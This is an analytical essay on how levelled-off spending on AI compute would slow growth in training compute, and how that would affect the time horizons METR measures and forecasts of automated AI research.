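The calculation so far covers one run on one new cluster. If a developer builds a cluster every year for the same real cost and trains its largest model on it, growth drops to 1.4× a year as soon as the cost stops rising. The developer's whole fleet grows differently, because each year's chips add to those it already has. Epoch AI notes that, across the industry, flat capital spending can still enlarge the stock of compute for years.

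The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer's purchases had grown at that rate for a long time, and count the last year's purchases as 1. Those of the year before were 0.4, then 0.16, and so on, so the whole stock is

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

If the developer's spending then stays flat, its purchases grow only 1.4× a year. In the first year it adds 1.4, and the stock grows 1.84× to 3.07. In the second year it adds 1.96, and the stock grows 1.64×. Growth gradually approaches 1.4×, but after four years the stock is seven times its starting size, compared with 3.8 times if its growth had slowed to 1.4× immediately.

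This ignores the retirement of old chips. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts the useful life of AI hardware at about five years. Retiring chips at that age makes little difference at first, because the fleet grew so quickly that five-year-old chips supply very little of its computing power.

A developer that rents its chips may see a much more abrupt change. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If a developer's yearly rental bill levels off, it can get newer chips only by giving up older ones. Suppose it rents at fixed prices under five-year contracts, because the owner needs about five years of payments to cover the cost of the hardware. After years of rapid growth, most of its contracts are recent, so few expire soon.

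The table compares the fleet's yearly growth in these cases. All of them assume computing power per dollar improves 1.4× a year throughout, which means spending on new chips had been growing about 1.8× a year beforehand.

| Year after spending levels off | Flat purchases, no retirements | Flat purchases, chips retired after five years | Flat rental bill, five-year contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84× | 1.83× | 1.07× |
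| 2 | 1.64× | 1.63× | 1.16× |
| 3 | 1.55× | 1.53× | 1.34× |
| 4 | 1.49× | 1.46× | 1.64× |
| 5 | 1.46× | 1.40× | 1.97× |

With a flat rental bill, the fleet grows only 7% in the first year. It catches up later, when the large contracts from the end of the boom expire and the same money rents far better chips. Over the five years its growth averages exactly 1.4× a year. Real contracts differ in length, and developers can renegotiate them, so the actual path would be smoother. Still, "spending levels off" can mean two things. The yearly cost of the chips in use stops rising at once if the yearly bill levels off, but it keeps rising for several years if only purchases do, because the developer goes on adding to its fleet.

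Developers may also train on slightly older chips. In Nesov's 2026 forecast, they often use the newest machines to serve customers and the previous generation to train the next model. A slowdown in purchases would then affect the largest training runs about a year after it affected the data centres.

### Moving compute from other work to training

A developer can also enlarge its biggest run without enlarging its fleet, by giving that run a larger share of its compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

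Serving customers takes another large portion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI. The figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and the $5 billion depends on an assumption about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. Based on these figures, final training runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending.

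A three-month run can use at most a quarter of a year's computing, so the 7% of OpenAI's compute that went to final runs does not mean those runs could have been 14 times larger. If all of the 7% had gone into one such run, it would have occupied about 28% of the fleet while it lasted. That is close to Nesov's forecasts for 2028 to 2031, in which pretraining takes 25–30% of a developer's power.

If this developer's purchases levelled off but it wanted its largest run to keep growing 5× a year, the run's share of the fleet would have to rise from 28% to 77% in the first year, because the fleet would grow 1.84×. In the second year, a three-month run would need more than twice the whole fleet. The developer could still reach that year's target with about 82% of its chips by extending the run to eight and a half months, near the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. In the third year, it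 could not reach the target even if it used all its chips for the longest worthwhile run.

The example is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of one or two more years of such growth. It is also close to the most a developer could do, because it would leave hardly any chips for other work. A more moderate shift, such as doubling the share of the fleet that goes to the largest run, still provides as much extra compute as two years of hardware progress.

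Moving money from experiments to final runs may buy slightly more computation than these figures suggest. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. But they also assume that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If developers spent the extra money on reinforcement learning, each dollar could buy fewer FLOP.

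OpenAI has recently moved in the opposite direction. Research and development took nearly three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 but about half of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's split in 2025 was $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If serving customers kept taking a larger share of a fixed budget, training compute would take more than two years to double. For example, if the share for research and development fell from 50% to 40% in one year, and final runs kept the same share of research spending, a 1.4× gain from hardware would shrink to 1.12×.

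### What would make the doubling time longer or shorter

Training compute would therefore double about every two years if a developer spent the same inflation-adjusted amount on its largest run each time, used its chips equally well, and bought hardware that improved about 1.4× a year. The last condition is the most doubtful over a long period.

In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader argued that hardware gains might drop to near zero if chipmakers' research budgets levelled off along with spending on chips. Nesov replied that the benefits of spending in 2022–2030 were still to come. Bloom and colleagues' findings also suggest a more gradual decline.

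Suppose the price-performance of AI chips responds to research as transistor counts did, and research effort stops growing when spending does. Compute would start out growing 1.4× a year and would first double after 2.2 years. Ten years after spending levelled off, compute would be doubling every 3.4 years, and it would have grown 13-fold, instead of the 29-fold that a steady 1.4× a year would give. A second 2,000-fold increase would take about 50 years instead of 22. This is closer to a pessimistic case than a central one, because sales of other chips could keep research growing.

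The number format could matter just as much within a few years. Nesov estimates that on Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on earlier chips. In 8-bit operations, each piece of Rubin silicon is 3.5 times as fast as its Blackwell counterpart and costs perhaps 1.9 times as much to run in a data centre, so each dollar buys about 1.8 times as much computation. If the two generations are two years apart, computation per dollar improves by 1.36× a year, close to the usual 1.4×.

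The same estimates imply that Rubin is only about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell for 16-bit training. Since it costs 1.9 times as much, each dollar would buy about 16% less computation. At constant spending, a developer that couldn't train its largest models in 8-bit numbers would therefore get no increase in compute from the new chips. One that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers when it moved to Rubin would get a large one-time gain.

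Several other gains could shorten the doubling time temporarily. The table converts each into years of hardware progress at 1.4× a year.

| One-time change | Extra training compute | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's profit falls by 25% of a system's cost | 1.3× | 0.9 years |
| Developer reuses buildings and power supply | 1.4× | 1.1 years |
| Largest run takes twice the share of the fleet | 2× | 2.1 years |
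| Run lasts 8.6 months instead of 3.5 | 2.5× | 2.7 years |

The second row comes from Nesov's description of a steady state, in which an AI company spends $200 billion every two years on 5 GW of data centres. Of this, $140 billion pays for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. Buildings last 10–15 years, so once power and cooling requirements stopped changing, the company could put new chips in old sites and spend nearly all the money on hardware.

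The last two rows don't require a larger fleet, but they raise the cost of the run itself because it uses more chip-hours. They can speed up the growth of training compute when a developer's total budget is flat, but not when its budget for each run is flat. A developer that made all four changes would increase its training compute about ninefold, equivalent to nearly seven years of hardware progress. If it spread the changes over a decade, training compute would double about every 15 months during that decade, and would then take two years or more to double.

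## How would slower compute growth affect AI progress?

If training compute doubled only every two years, AI would probably improve more slowly, but how much more slowly would depend on progress in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. But finding them takes experiments, which also need compute, so that progress would eventually slow too unless AI systems did enough of the research to make up for it.

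Researchers measure the combined effect of compute and algorithms as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, as Epoch AI estimates, effective compute grows 15× a year. If compute growth fell to 1.4× a year and algorithms kept improving 3×, effective compute would grow 4.2× a year, which is 53% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute, effective compute would grow only about 1.8× a year, or 21% of the old pace on the same scale.

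### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Effective compute is an input, so a forecast also needs a measure of what AI systems can do. A common choice is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

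METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because the agent is more reliable on shorter tasks.

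An agent with a two-hour horizon usually works for much less than two hours, because agents tend to be several times faster than people. It also may not be able to do two hours of a professional's ordinary work. The test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most real work depends on context and has less clear goals.

### A model in which compute limits research

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly. The first of its two equations is

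Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of that compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments make algorithms improve faster, but each further percentage gain is harder to find. Developers therefore have to keep increasing E to keep algorithms improving by the same percentage every year. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

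If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute, the two equations combine into

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

These are logarithmic growth rates, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that γ stayed constant. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

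This result depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more compute. Past trends can't easily show whether compute or labour was the limit, because developers' staff and compute grew at the same time.

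Counting human researchers as an input to algorithmic research changes the result only slightly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a 67% weight among the inputs and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still affects the horizon directly and staff had been growing much more slowly than compute.

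### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

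A single slope fitted to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest ones short of data. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95% and gave a γ of about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

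This is reasonable support for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two model families. It is no evidence for the second equation, because the test holds algorithms fixed and so can't show whether compute or labour limits their improvement.

The researchers also combined γ with METR's trend to estimate that better algorithms make compute about 3.5× as useful each year. This estimate is close to Epoch AI's, but its 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

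### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computation per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

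AI agents would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would take about two years to reach 12 hours.

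The delays would be even longer if γ falls as models get larger. The remaining curve in the Llama and Qwen data is weak evidence that it does. When the researchers allowed for this decline, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

If spending levelled off, compute growth could fall from 5× to 1.4× a year. In this model, once algorithmic progress had also slowed, the horizon would double about every 33 months instead of every seven.

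### What the 2026 measurements show

Horizons have since grown much faster than the trend the forecast starts from. In January, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24. By early March, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

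METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

If AI agents' 50% horizon is a work week, they are only about two doublings away from one-month tasks. They would reach that length around mid-2027 at the recent pace, or in early 2028 if the doubling time went back to seven months. Slower compute growth would not have much effect by either date, so the forecast of 2033 is probably far too late. Slower growth is more likely to delay the 80% milestone. If the 80% horizon is still about a tenth of the 50% horizon, it would reach one month in mid-2028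 at the recent pace, or around the end of 2029 with a seven-month doubling time.

The faster trend is also a problem for the model. Horizons have recently grown almost twice as fast as in the model's 2019–2025 trend, but there is no sign that the 5× yearly growth in training compute has sped up to match. Unless the measurements are misleading, something else must have sped up progress.

One possible cause of the faster progress since 2024 is reinforcement learning, which developers began to scale up quickly around then. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow much faster than the total. That hadn't happened by November, when horizons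 were still doubling every 3.6 months, or about 10× a year.

Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the faster trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift the date of a milestone by about four months at the recent pace.

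However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A constant γ is therefore at best an approximation, and a trend that includes the easier range may predict progress on longer tasks poorly.

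### Could automated research make up for slower compute growth?

AI systems may already be speeding up algorithmic progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

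The estimate is rough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The report also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

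*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4× a year, and a shortage of compute for experiments might appear only after that growth slowed. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if budgets levelled off.

The version of Whitfill and colleagues' equation that includes labour can give a rough idea of how much automation it would take to offset a slowdown. The table assumes that compute growth falls from 5× to 1.4× a year and that the horizon had been doubling every seven months. Research labour includes people and AI systems that do equivalent work.

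| Growth in research labour after compute slows | Horizon growth compared with before | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 38 months |
| 1.6× a year, as before | 31% | 23 months |
| 5× a year | 61% | 12 months |
| 22× a year | 100% | 7 months |

A single jump in productivity would speed up research only for a while. As improvements got harder to find, growth would fall back to the pace set by compute and labour. To offset the slowdown fully, research labour would have to keep growing 22× a year. That is hard to imagine with human staff but less so with AI systems, since developers can run many copies and each generation is more capable.

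The equation may be too optimistic about automation, because it lets labour replace compute without limit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, limits this substitution in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In that model, automated coding speeds up research less and less as experiments run short of compute. AI systems can partly compensate with better "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn more from each one.

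In the model's median case, better research taste isn't enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or coding. Each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress could accelerate even if compute stopped growing.

Models are still weak at this kind of judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

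### What the AI Futures Project assumes about compute

The December 2025 model assumes that growth in the leading developer's compute and staff will slow. With one forecaster's median settings, its predicted date for full automation of coding was about five years later than the previous model's. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and treating experiment compute as a separate input accounted for about one more. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold back progress, before counting any help from AI.

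Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their outlook sharply in November, mainly because of METR's report. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

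Several of their methods extend recent trends, such as the rise in employees' reported productivity, but those trends occurred while developers' compute was growing quickly. Another method keeps the existing AI Futures Model, including its slower compute growth, and selects the simulations that match METR's estimate. This method gives a median date of February 2027. Neither approach shows what would happen if compute levelled off now.

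The timing of a slowdown matters more for these forecasts than its size. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that compute scaling would start slowing in about four years, around the time AI might begin to speed up research substantially. If METR is right, that speed-up has come before the slowdown. Slower compute growth from 2028 or 2029 would come too late to affect the 2027 forecasts, but it would matter a great deal if those forecasts are several years too early.

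### Why the effect would come late

Even without automated research, capabilities would probably keep improving quickly for a while after compute growth slowed. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute scaling slowed a lot by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and they only gradually run out of the best ideas for experiments on a given amount of compute. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies could use their existing staff and chips better if they weren't constantly expanding.

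Whitfill and colleagues' equations can produce either a short lag or a long one. If experimental compute had been growing by a factor of g a year and then stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after

1 / (λ × ln g) years

With g at 5 and λ at 1, this takes seven and a half months. To match the commenter's guess, λ would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.3, so doubling the compute for experiments would at first speed up algorithmic progress by only 15–23%. The forecast leaves out any lag, although Whitfill and colleagues note that there must be some delay between getting compute and releasing better models.

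If spending levelled off, the lag would be even longer, because data centres already under construction would keep adding compute. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, as it did before, two extra years would make it about 11 times as long, which is nearly enough to go from one-week tasks to three-month tasks.
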